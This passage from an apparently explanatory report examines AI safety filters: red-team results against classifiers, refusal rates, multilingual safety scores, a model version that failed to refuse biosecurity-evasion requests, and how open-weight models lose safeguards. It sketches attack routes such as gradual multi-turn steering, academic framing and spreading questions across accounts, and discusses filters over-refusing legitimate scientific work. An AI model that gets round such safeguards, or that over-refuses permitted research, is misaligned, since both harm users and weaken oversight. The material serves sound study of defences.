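If the older pair increased the compute needed to run the model by 23%, the figure reported for the original filters, the final system would increase it by about 0.8%.

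Four of the attacks on the older pair got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work. One such attack defeated the single classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the paid program found one that worked on either of the last two systems, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Determined experts can still sometimes defeat strong filters across a whole subject, but they need substantial effort and automated tools.

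The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the older pair is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final system were only as hard to break as the older pair, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This assumes that attempts are independent and the testers equally skilled. The reduction in cost is much more certain.

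Anthropic measured refusal rates on real traffic by running the final system in the background on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The system flagged one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so needless refusals should be rarer than that.

Refusals are unlikely to fall evenly on all users, however. Suppose the filter refuses 0.05% of all queries, and scientists in one field send 0.1% of all queries but half of the refused ones. The filter would then block a quarter of their queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

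Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these errors. Its filters block what it calls a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Filters therefore also keep knowledge from some legitimate users, but correcting a filter costs a company far less than pretraining a model again.

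### Results from current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, since replaced by version 5.2, reports how the model handles plain requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic tested the models without their outside filters, first with no added instructions and then with the instructions the Claude app places before every conversation.

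| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, alone → with app instructions | Refusals of harmless requests, alone → with app instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

A page of instructions is among the easiest safeguards to add, and it cut Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe replies to about one-eleventh of what it had been. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the replies it counted as unsafe discouraged the activity but still included practical details.

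The averages could hide poor results in one language. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each language, an overall rate of 94.67% could mean perfect results in six languages and only 63% in the seventh. Lee and colleagues' results for earlier Anthropic models suggest that a gap that large is unlikely for plain requests. All seven languages also have far more text online than Swahili, so the test provides little evidence about languages with the least.

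Long conversations are harder to safeguard. When a simulated user gradually steered the discussion toward a harmful outcome involving children, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations without the app's instructions and 100% with them. Anthropic's reviewers also found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to harmful requests framed as academic or historical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar weakness in 2024 models, so two years of training against jailbreaks have not entirely removed it.

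With its filters on, Fable 5.1 resisted most outside attacks. The testing company Trajectory Labs worked on cyberattack tasks for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to get answers to 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. When the filters flag a cybersecurity request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer, but without the newer model's extra ability.

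An external test of OpenAI's newest flagship model shows why companies use several layers of safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, compares versions of the model with different safeguards. With its external classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused much more often under the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout the testing, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the early model failed to refuse.

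The episode also shows that a model can lose refusals its predecessor had. SecureBio noticed the loss because it tested the model without its filters, which would have hidden the problem in a test of the complete product.

Google publishes less that outsiders can use. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety scores only as changes from the previous version. The scores for general text safety and multilingual safety each changed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Without the underlying rates, readers cannot tell whether Gemini was already very safe or had just not improved. The card's automated safety tests are also not comparable with the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since followed this model with Gemini 4.

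### Hosted models and open-weight models

A company that hosts a model controls everything between the user and the weights, so it can filter each exchange, review conversations afterward and close accounts. It can also treat users differently. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behavior for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and has worked on safeguards that take earlier conversations into account. Such safeguards could catch the combinations of harmless-looking questions that Glukhov and colleagues studied, but they are less effective against someone who spreads the questions across several accounts or companies.

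A host can also repair a safeguard after release. In mid-2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that known technique, and attackers will look for others, but every user got the repair at once.

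Nobody can impose a filter on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the filter is a separate program. Users who run the model themselves can leave it out, along with the developer's instructions and any probe. They can also fine-tune away the refusals, and if Ji and colleagues are right, the model's pretraining will make this easier. A business that offers an open-weight model to customers can still add filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but these protect only its own service.

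For hosted models, then, the breadth of pretraining is a weaker reason to restrict the corpus than it was in 2023, at least for the dangerous subjects companies guard most closely. This doesn't extend to everything a model learned, because a classifier trained to recognize weapons research won't stop someone from using the model to work out where a stranger lives.

Filtering the corpus remains the more durable protection for open-weight models, as O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests showed. The same is true of a hosted model if someone steals its weights. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra partly because anyone who obtained one could run the model without the filters around it.
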